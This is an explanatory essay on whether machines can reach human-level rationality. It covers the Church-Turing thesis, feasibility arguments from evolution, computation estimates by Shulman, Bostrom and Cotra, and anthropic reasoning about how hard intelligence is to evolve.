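# Can Human Rationality Be Built into a Machine, or Does the Attempt Have a Dead End?

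## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that people do by thinking. Since the field began in the middle of the twentieth century, some of its researchers have hoped to build a machine with the full range of human reasoning, and critics have replied that they never will. The optimists usually argue from biology that natural selection produced human reasoning out of ordinary matter, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The critics appeal to mathematical logic, the amount of computation required, the complexity of living things or the laws of physics. Some of them accept that machines may match people but expect progress to stop soon afterwards. The two sides often argue about different questions, because "rationality", "possible" and "dead end" each have more than one meaning.

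### Human rationality, flaws included

Aristotle called humans rational animals because they can base their behaviour on thought and reason. Scholars now divide rationality into two kinds. *Rationality*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, separates epistemic rationality, which concerns what is true, from instrumental rationality, which concerns what to do.

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, gives the example of looking around a room and forming an idea of where the bookcase is. If something goes wrong with your eyes or brain, you may walk over to get a book and find no bookcase there. Much of this happens without words, so epistemic rationality covers ordinary seeing as well as explicit argument.

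Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve your goals, given your beliefs. A woman who wants to catch the eight o'clock train and knows that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes should leave by twenty to eight. A person can be rational in this sense without being rational in what they believe, and the reverse. Someone who walks towards an imaginary bookcase to get a book is acting sensibly on a false belief. If the woman leaves for her train at ten to eight, despite knowing how long the walk takes, she has true beliefs but chooses badly.

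Both kinds come in degrees. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes guides to better decisions, defines each as a "capacity and propensity". Propensity matters because many people can weigh evidence but don't bother. Human rationality is the mix of ability and habit that people actually have, including its familiar flaws. For example, people sit through a dull film because they paid for the ticket, and they notice evidence for their own opinions sooner than evidence against them. A machine that erred as often as a person, perhaps in different situations, would match human rationality without being an ideal reasoner.

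The distinction between ideal and human reasoning matters because no human being comes close to the ideal. Take a statement that joins simple claims with "and", "or" and "not". A person can check whether it is true whatever the facts are by testing it against every combination of true and false for those claims. With *n* simple claims there are 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty claims give more than a billion, and testing one every second would take 34 years. An ideal reasoner would recognise every statement of this kind that is always true, and people do not. So a proof that no machine can reason ideally would leave open whether a machine can reason as well as we do, or reach bounded optimality, the best performance that limited computing power allows.

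The human standard also requires breadth. Human-level AI here means a machine that matches people across nearly all kinds of thinking, including those its builders did not pick out in advance. A pocket calculator falls short of this standard because it beats everybody at arithmetic but can't plan a holiday.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Some of the best-known objections to machine reasoning concern what computers cannot compute, and they depend on definitions from the 1930s.

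An algorithm is a recipe so exact that a person can follow it without thinking about what it is for. Logicians speak of an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. Anyone who carries them out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
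3. A human being could do the work, at least in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
4. The work takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions. The logician's test of every combination also meets them, but it is too long to use on anything except short statements.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made this loose idea exact. He described an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine, with an endless paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does by specifying, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next.

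The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a complete machine for addition with only six rules. The machine represents a number *n* as *n* + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 starts as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, moves right to the zero and replaces it with a one, which joins the two blocks. The tape now holds nine ones, one too many, so the machine returns to the left end, erases another one and halts. The remaining eight ones stand for 7.

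Turing also showed how to design a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. Almost every modern digital computer follows this plan, using one device to run a different program for each job.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person could work out by following exact rules by rote. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who reached equivalent results independently. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing argued for the thesis by analysing what such a clerk does. The clerk distinguishes a finite number of symbols, takes in a limited stretch of paper at once, and passes through a finite number of relevant states of mind. A Turing machine can imitate each of these features. Further evidence is that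 logicians have tried many other ways to make "effective method" exact, some of which look nothing like Turing's machine, and all of them have turned out to define the same set of functions.

Logicians accept the thesis, but nobody has proved it as a mathematical theorem, because one side of it is an informal idea. A proof from axioms would only move the doubt to the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records some dissent. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all the definitions. Kurt Gödel thought that a mind in use keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

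Turing proved that there are problems no Turing machine can solve. For example, none can determine, for every statement of standard predicate logic, whether a proof of it exists. If Turing machines are a fair model of modern computers, such a result applies to any computer "that we could ever build", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. But this limit weakens the case for machine reasoning only if people can solve the problems that the machines cannot.

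The thesis also does not establish that a computer can think like a person. It covers rote work, and the fourth condition excludes insight by definition. An argument from the thesis to a reasoning machine needs the further premise that a computer can reproduce closely enough whatever the brain does when a person has an insight. Many bolder claims about minds and physics are now called the Church-Turing thesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of them as "at best very distant relatives" of what Church and Turing proposed.

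### Four claims and three kinds of dead end

Someone who predicts that machines will reason like people may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that a machine with human rationality is possible in principle, meaning that logic and physical law permit it, however much money or time it would take to build. If this is false, the project has a dead end in the strictest sense, because no amount of money or ingenuity could make it succeed.

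A bolder claim is that the machine is feasible, meaning that people could build it with resources they could obtain. A machine that is possible in principle may be far from feasible, as a thought experiment about conversation shows. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A table could, in principle, list every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each, and a machine could pass the test by looking up its answers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the table "works" but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If each remark could be any of a thousand sentences, ten remarks allow 10³⁰ different conversations, and every further remark multiplies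 the total by a thousand.

The table is too large to build, but a smaller program might still be able to hold a conversation. To rule that out, a critic would have to defend the much stronger claim, spelled out by Aaronson, that every program able to pass the test is exponentially inefficient, so that the table is essentially the best anyone can do. Human brains hold long conversations and are nowhere near as large as the table, so the critic must also explain why no program could use whatever makes the brain efficient. If such an argument succeeded, the project would again have a dead end, because every method would require more resources than people could supply. The machine might still be possible in principle.

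Whether present methods will produce the machine is a separate question. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings that a training process adjusts to fit data. This approach may stop improving before it reaches human rationality, which would be a dead end for the method but would leave other approaches open. Refining the gearwheels of mechanical calculators would never have produced a modern computer, but electronics did. A permanent flaw in neural networks would therefore not show that the project fails, and proof that a reasoning machine is possible in principle would not be a reason to expect one from the methods now in use.

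Finally, some authors claim that machine ability can go far beyond the human level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine could design better ones. On this view, each generation would build a more capable successor. The corresponding dead end is a ceiling, a level of ability beyond which further improvement is impossible or would take too many resources. A ceiling just above human ability would refute Good's picture but still allow machines to match people, while a ceiling below human ability would end the project itself if it held for every method.

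### Behaviour without consciousness

The question is about what people can build. It leaves aside whether a rational machine would be conscious, in the sense that there would be something it is like to be that machine. It also leaves aside whether the machine would understand anything, the subject of a famous argument by the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another. By following the rules, he hands out written answers in Chinese, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle assumes that these answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and argues that a program that produces them does not thereby understand anything. His conclusion is about what a machine that behaves like a person would still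 lack, so it gives no reason to doubt that people can build such a machine.

Searle made the same point about machines in general. He answered the question of whether a machine could think by saying that "we are precisely such machines", and he regarded it as an empirical matter whether materials unlike those of the brain could do the same job. But he denied that thermostats and adding machines literally have beliefs, and a follower might object that a program without real beliefs cannot be epistemically rational. That objection is about the word "belief". For the question of what engineers can build, it is enough that the machine's internal record of the world fits the evidence and guides its actions.

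### What the evidence could settle

The argument from evolution concerns whether machine rationality is possible in principle. Human beings show that matter can reason, though they don't show what it would take to build a copy. The evolutionary record could also be evidence about feasibility, since how often intelligence arose, and how long it took, could indicate how hard it is to find by trial and error. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because the record can only be studied on a planet where intelligence did arise.

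Claimed proofs of impossibility start from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, from the amount of computation that learning requires, or from the complexity of human behaviour. A sound proof would settle the question for whatever it covers, so the dispute is over whether the premises describe real people and machines. Physical limits on energy, heat and signal speed could establish that there is a ceiling on machine rationality, but finding out whether it is near the human level or far above it requires numbers.

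History gives weaker evidence, but of a kind available nowhere else. Experts have sometimes dismissed a technical goal that engineers then reached, and these cases can help us judge how much weight a confident "never" deserves. Past forecasts and abandoned methods in AI also give us reason to be cautious about optimistic predictions, and about treating the failure of a method as the failure of the whole project. Experiments on machines are the most direct evidence about present methods. A success shows that the tested ability is feasible under the conditions of the test, while a failure counts only against a particular machine or, at most, its method.

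## The argument that what evolution built, engineers can build

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reasoned that if nature has evolved something, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared thought with flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, and brains likewise show that matter can think. Moravec also hoped that machines would match people within about a decade, and he was wrong, but his comparison doesn't depend on the date.

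Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do this, people can produce human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. The reason to believe the second premise is that evolution has no foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have needed help from a superior intelligence, processes that no mechanism can copy, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. To make these doubts explicit, he reworded both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must now deny that evolution produced intelligence this way, and the step from evolution to engineers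 becomes easier to accept.

### What the existence of people proves

Evolution produced human reasoning by ordinary physical processes, which is enough to show that building it is possible in principle. A person is an existence proof, an actual case showing that such reasoning can exist. This holds no matter how slow or lucky evolution was.

A critic who rejects this conclusion has to say that something beyond physics contributes to human reasoning. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that a non-physical process steers the brain in a way nobody could reproduce. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

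The existence proof is about physical systems in general, but most people who predict thinking machines have digital computers in mind. Their argument also needs the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as we like. If the principle were false, engineers might still build a machine that uses the same physical processes as the brain. Chalmers makes this reply to critics who think the brain does something no computer can do. In his view, their arguments would rule out one way of building a thinking machine, but not the possibility of building one.

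Feasibility is harder to establish because evolution had a planet full of animals and hundreds of millions of years, and engineers have neither. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two ways to bridge this gap, one relying on the skill of engineers and the other on the speed of computers.

### The argument from problem difficulty

The version that relies on skill treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is fairly easy. It has four premises:

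1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom consider it well established that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant that engineers will probably solve any problem that is not extremely difficult. The other two premises need closer examination.

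"Non-hard" means evolution had a fairly smooth path to human intelligence and did not need extraordinary luck. Our existence is weak evidence for this because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens (an observation selection effect).

Even if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, it doesn't follow that engineers can produce it, because evolution could run far more trials than they can. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. An engineer who tested a billion designs every second would need about 30 trillion years to test 10³⁰ of them, so engineers must search much more efficiently than evolution did.

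Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for engineers' cleverness has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone with enough faith in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind selection, and so would not need the argument.

Moravec gave a reason to think that clever search is possible. If a designer looks for the best arrangement of parts by trying every one, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parts. Thirty parts with two options each have 2³⁰ arrangements, or about a billion. But a designer who perfects five parts at a time, and then treats each group as finished, needs only six rounds of 2⁵ trials, or 192 in all, plus some work to fit the groups together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution also built in stages, from proteins to cells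 to organs, so this shortcut helps both evolution and engineers. It works well only if the designer can judge each group separately.

### How engineers have done against evolution

Comparing engineered designs with evolved ones provides some evidence about how far engineering skill goes. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), by the research group AI Impacts, is a plan to collect such comparisons systematically. It lists more than thirty candidate problems, from flying and pumping blood to detecting light and storing energy. For each problem, the group wanted to find out how long engineers took to match evolution's best design, how long they then took to double its performance, and how efficient their first successful designs were. The published plan contains no results, so the evidence still consists of separate cases.

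The optimists' favourite example is flight. In Moravec's account, the early obstacle was the lack of an engine powerful enough for its weight. Once engineers had one, they could build poor aeroplanes and improve them by experiment, and within a few decades they had far surpassed biological flight. He concluded that AI researchers similarly needed more computing power.

How aeroplanes compare with birds depends on what we measure. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more, but they can't find their own food, heal their wounds or reproduce. Engineers succeeded partly because they left out the abilities they didn't need. Builders of human-level AI can leave out less, because their goal covers nearly all kinds of thinking.

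Running is a less encouraging case. A team led by Samuel Burden of the University of Washington and Maxwell Donelan of Simon Fraser University collected data from dozens of studies that bear on how animals and robots run. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024) reports that animals did better in almost every case. Kaushik Jayaram, an engineer on the team, found it "confounding" that two centuries of intense engineering had produced spacecraft but no robot significantly better than an animal at moving through natural surroundings.

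To find the cause, the team also compared five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (the muscles or motors), sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better, according to the comparison quoted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*. The animals' advantage came from how well the parts worked together. Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, says that the parts do not explain the gap.

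This result shows that a designer who takes the shortcut of working on one group of parts at a time can perfect every group and still build a poor runner. Thought may be similar, since a person planning a journey uses memory, language, arithmetic and a sense of what other people will do, all at once. If so, better components alone will not produce human rationality. However, the study describes the robots of 2024, which could run, though less well than animals. It shows that engineers can lag behind evolution for a long time, but not that they can never catch up.

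### Building without understanding

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this point to answer the many people who doubt that engineers can build an intelligent machine when nobody fully understands intelligence. The page adds that modern AI has advanced through gradient descent, an automatic procedure for adjusting a neural network, which does not require its users to understand intelligence either.

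The reply is right that, in principle, builders don't need to understand human intelligence to produce it. Parents also produce it without understanding it, although they rely on biological machinery that evolution had already built. But builders who lack that understanding have to search for a design that works, and their project is feasible only if they have the resources to complete the search. We can roughly estimate those resources by asking how much computation it would take to run evolution again on a computer.

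### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom's version of the argument that relies on computing speed assumes that engineers would use genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was non-hard for evolution.
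3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through.

The conclusion is that engineers will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms on an enormous computer, without needing to understand how thinking works.

When Shulman and Bostrom estimate the size of evolution's work, they leave out most of it. Engineers can plug their computers into the mains, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy. The relevant part is the evolution of nervous systems, which took less than a billion years. The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, include the similar thought that evolution apparently spent most of its time at the lower levels, perhaps on simple cells that had not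 yet developed sex.

A computer has to run a brain to score it, so the computing power needed depends on how many neurons were alive at a time. Most of them belonged to insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so humans accounted for at most 10¹⁸ neurons, or a ten-millionth of the total.

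A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s (floating-point operations, a type of arithmetic operation, per second) to keep pace with a real one. Simulating all 10²⁵ neurons would therefore take 10²⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, the simulation would last as long as evolution did. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster, at 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

That figure is a rate, which is easy to confuse with a total. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer running at 10³⁷ FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Engineers willing to wait ten years could perform the same total on a computer a tenth as fast.

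Both numbers depend greatly on the model's level of detail. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, requires over a thousand times as much computation as the simple model. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments require 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats a group of neurons as a unit could require 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

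| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay a billion years in one year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10⁴³ to 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom should be about 10³⁴. The figure of 10³¹ would be right only if a neuron required a thousandth of an operation per second.

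The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress at the pace of the time would not close the gap. When they wrote, the world's fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace would make a supercomputer about 10¹⁵ times faster, reaching about 10³¹ FLOP/s. That is roughly the minimum they state, but only a thousandth of the minimum their inputs imply.

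### How much of the cost engineers could avoid

Engineers would not need to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. Evolution also gets stuck on designs that are better than any slight variation but worse than some very different design. Engineers could select directly for reasoning, using tests that gradually get harder.

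Shulman and Bostrom think that such improvements could save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they cannot say how many. They mention 5, 10 or 25 as possibilities, and they estimate that the argument might require as many as 30. Without knowing the size of the saving, we can't conclude that the method is feasible, but we can't rule it out either, because a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would bring the less demanding versions within reach of existing machines.

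Simulating evolution could take more computing than the estimate suggests, because the estimate covers brains but not the world they live in. Evolution took place in the real world, but a computer would have to simulate one, and simulating every particle in it would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence requires anything so realistic. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, an online discussion of a later estimate, one participant similarly suggests that the training might look more like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. The amount of computing needed also depends on luck. If only one planet in a million with animals like ours ever produced human intelligence, engineers might have to repeat the whole simulation about a million times.

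The 1976 comments on Moravec question whether speed was the real obstacle. They suggest that even a billion times more computing power might not produce human-level intelligence with the AI ideas of the time, but that the computers of 1976 might achieve it if programmed well enough. They also criticise the inference that machines need neural networks because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Engineers may be able to use designs that evolution could never reach, in which case the resources evolution needed would be a poor guide to what engineers need.

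### Evolution compared with real training runs

The later estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who used several facts about living things to forecast how much computation advanced AI would need. For evolution, she multiplied 10²⁵ FLOP/s, her figure for all animal nervous systems together, by 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons is about 3,000 times larger because they assume a rate 1,000 times higher and a period about three times longer. Their least computationally demanding model gives 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's figure.

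Cotra treated her total as an upper bound, and other writers have argued that it is too high or too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, instead takes the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and converts it into computation at the rate achieved by a human brain or body. This gives upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. It is a weak check, since Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft that they had not fully fact-checked.

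Their review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, also lists other people's objections. Jennifer Lin argues that the estimate leaves out the search for a suitable architecture, and that including it would raise the estimate. Marius Hobbhahn argues for a lower estimate because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the supposed upper bound may be far too low.

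By 2025, public estimates for the largest training runs had reached a few times 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's total for evolution is more than a hundred trillion times larger, and it would still be over a trillion times larger than a run using a hundred times as much computation. Yet existing runs have produced systems that write working software and answer questions on almost any subject. Whatever these systems still lack, their makers got a good deal of useful reasoning with far less computation than Cotra estimates for evolution.

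The computation in a single human life is much closer to that of a training run. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated from the workings of the retina that a computer could do the job of a whole brain with about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. At that rate, the first 32 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, would take 10²³ instructions. If we count an instruction as roughly one FLOP, the largest training runs of 2025 used thousands of times as much computation as those 32 years. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, so this ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

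### Why training does not repeat evolution

Gradient descent takes less computation than evolution, partly because it gets more information from each trial. Suppose a neural network has a billion adjustable settings. An evolutionary search changes some of them at random and checks whether the network's score improves. The score is a single number that doesn't show which changes helped, so measuring the effect of each setting separately would take about a billion trials. Gradient descent uses calculus to work out, for every setting at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. The procedure then moves all the settings slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this with new data.

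Evolution and gradient descent also adjust different things. Evolution changes genes, which contain instructions for growing a brain that must then learn for itself. Gradient descent directly changes the settings that determine what the finished network does. Researchers choose the network's general structure in advance, whereas evolution shaped the general structure of animal brains. Training therefore resembles evolution in some ways and a lifetime of learning in others, and neither comparison shows how much computation training should need.

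Language models also learn from what people have written, an advantage evolution did not have when it produced human minds. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person thousands of years to read. The text contained facts that people had spent centuries discovering, as well as proofs, instructions, arguments and corrections of other people's mistakes.

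For this reason, the success of language models is poor evidence that engineers could produce intelligence from nothing, as evolution did. But engineers do not have to start from nothing, because they already have the written record. Gradient descent also does not always need human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It could do so because the rules of chess define exactly who has won, whereas few everyday tasks have such a clear measure of success.

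### Deery's objection about survival

The lack of a clear score is important to an objection by the philosopher Oisin Deery. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, Deery (2020) argues that survival needs are both the proper measure of a species' intelligence and the main force that shapes it. Machines have no such needs, so their builders would have to write a suitable equivalent into them or reproduce the process that shaped animals. Deery finds it unclear how to do either with hand-written rules, neural networks or both, and concludes that we cannot currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved creatures are.

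Deery has identified a real difficulty. Survival tests an animal's abilities together, and nobody has to decide beforehand which of them count. An animal that sees perfectly but never learns which berries are poisonous will not last long. Engineers, however, have to choose what to reward, and a system may become very good at earning that reward while remaining helpless at everything else, as AlphaZero is at anything but the board games it was trained to play.

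Survival, however, is an unreliable way to produce reasoning, since most species survive without human-like reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence has drawbacks, such as a higher need for energy and a slower childhood, and that learning is less useful where animals die young. Engineers can reward reasoning itself and create competition where it helps. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. But the agents only got better at hiding and seeking, so the experiment does not show that engineers can create a pressure as broad as survival.

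Rationality also does not require a wish to stay alive. A machine's goal may be to win a game or repair a bridge. If it pursued such goals as sensibly as a person would, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, it would meet the human standard even if its intelligence had a very different origin. Deery's conclusion is about intelligence like that of animals and what we can "currently" build, so it does not rule out such a machine.

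Language models may also get part of what Deery asks for from their training text. The people who wrote it had to eat, avoid danger and get along with their neighbours, and much of what they wrote is about how to do so. It is an open question whether a machine can learn enough from other people's accounts of these needs without having any of its own.

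## What the evolutionary record says about how hard intelligence is

The evolutionary argument assumes that human intelligence was non-hard, meaning that evolution could reach it without extraordinary luck. Our existence does not settle whether this is true. Carl Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* explains why intelligence differs from a trait like bat sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence here is a sign that it is fairly easy. The presence of intelligence is not a similar sign, because we could not have evolved on a planet without it, however hard it is to evolve.

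Shulman and Bostrom consider two extreme possibilities. In the first, simple brains improve smoothly into clever ones, and most planets with life end up with something like people. In the second, intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* lists things that may have had to go right for us, including a stabilising moon and an unlikely piece of chemistry that produced the first cells, but any intelligent species could write such a list about itself.

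Human existence still shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but this observation selection effect weakens the inference that engineers can feasibly build it, because a search that fails on almost every planet is a poor model for them to follow.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about how much you should infer from the fact that you exist, and there are two leading answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, which is some chosen group such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers over those with few, other things being equal.

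Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, but you can't communicate with the other rooms. You then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How did the coin land?

Under SSA, you start with even odds, because nobody would know their room number at first whether the coin landed heads or tails. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. What you learned is 100 times as likely if the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

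Under SIA, before you learn your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people who might be you. The discovery then favours heads by the same factor, so you end with even odds.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

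Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, we can't learn from our existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because all such beings come from planets where it did. We can still learn about traits that observers don't need, such as sonar. If sonar evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, and we think the two equally likely, then finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as probable as the first.

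SIA gives a much stronger result, because if intelligence is non-hard, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it needed the extreme luck described above. Someone who began with even odds should therefore favour non-hard intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard.

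Two facts moderate this result. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved much faster, fewer observers would find themselves on such an old planet. We also see no aliens, but if life that spreads between the stars were common, it might have occupied the Earth before us. So SIA may favour the view that intelligence takes a few billion years to evolve and that civilisations seldom spread between the stars, though evolving intelligence would still be far from requiring extreme luck.

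One reason to take SIA seriously is an analogy from Shulman. He imagines a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one listener on heads or a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is much more likely. SIA treats existing as similar to getting the call. The comparison is open to doubt, because a listener who gets no call can notice that, but someone who never exists can't notice anything. Betting gives another reason. If everyone in God's rooms bets on tails before learning their numbers, tails produces a thousand winners and heads only ten losers.

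Many people still object to settling a question about biology almost without looking at any biology. SIA has other strange consequences too. If you give any probability above zero to the hypothesis that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. It can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near-certainty, since simulated people could greatly outnumber others. Those who accept SIA despite these results already have strong support for the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve. For everyone else, the details of the evolutionary record matter, and SSA is a way to decide which of them are informative.

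SSA has its own weakness, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin toss contained only people who have learnt they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads would stay at one half. SIA avoids this problem because enlarging the class makes your own situation less typical but adds observers in exactly the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

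### Clever animals outside our ancestry

The selection effect guarantees that whatever was necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice or in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not exceedingly hard to evolve.

The octopus is the most striking example. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and deceive other birds to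 protect their food stores. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number, and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a brain as capable as a crow's from a primitive nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck. This makes it less likely that memory or tool use is the great obstacle to building a thinking machine, as someone who had never heard of such animals might reasonably have feared. The total probability that intelligence is hard is therefore lower.

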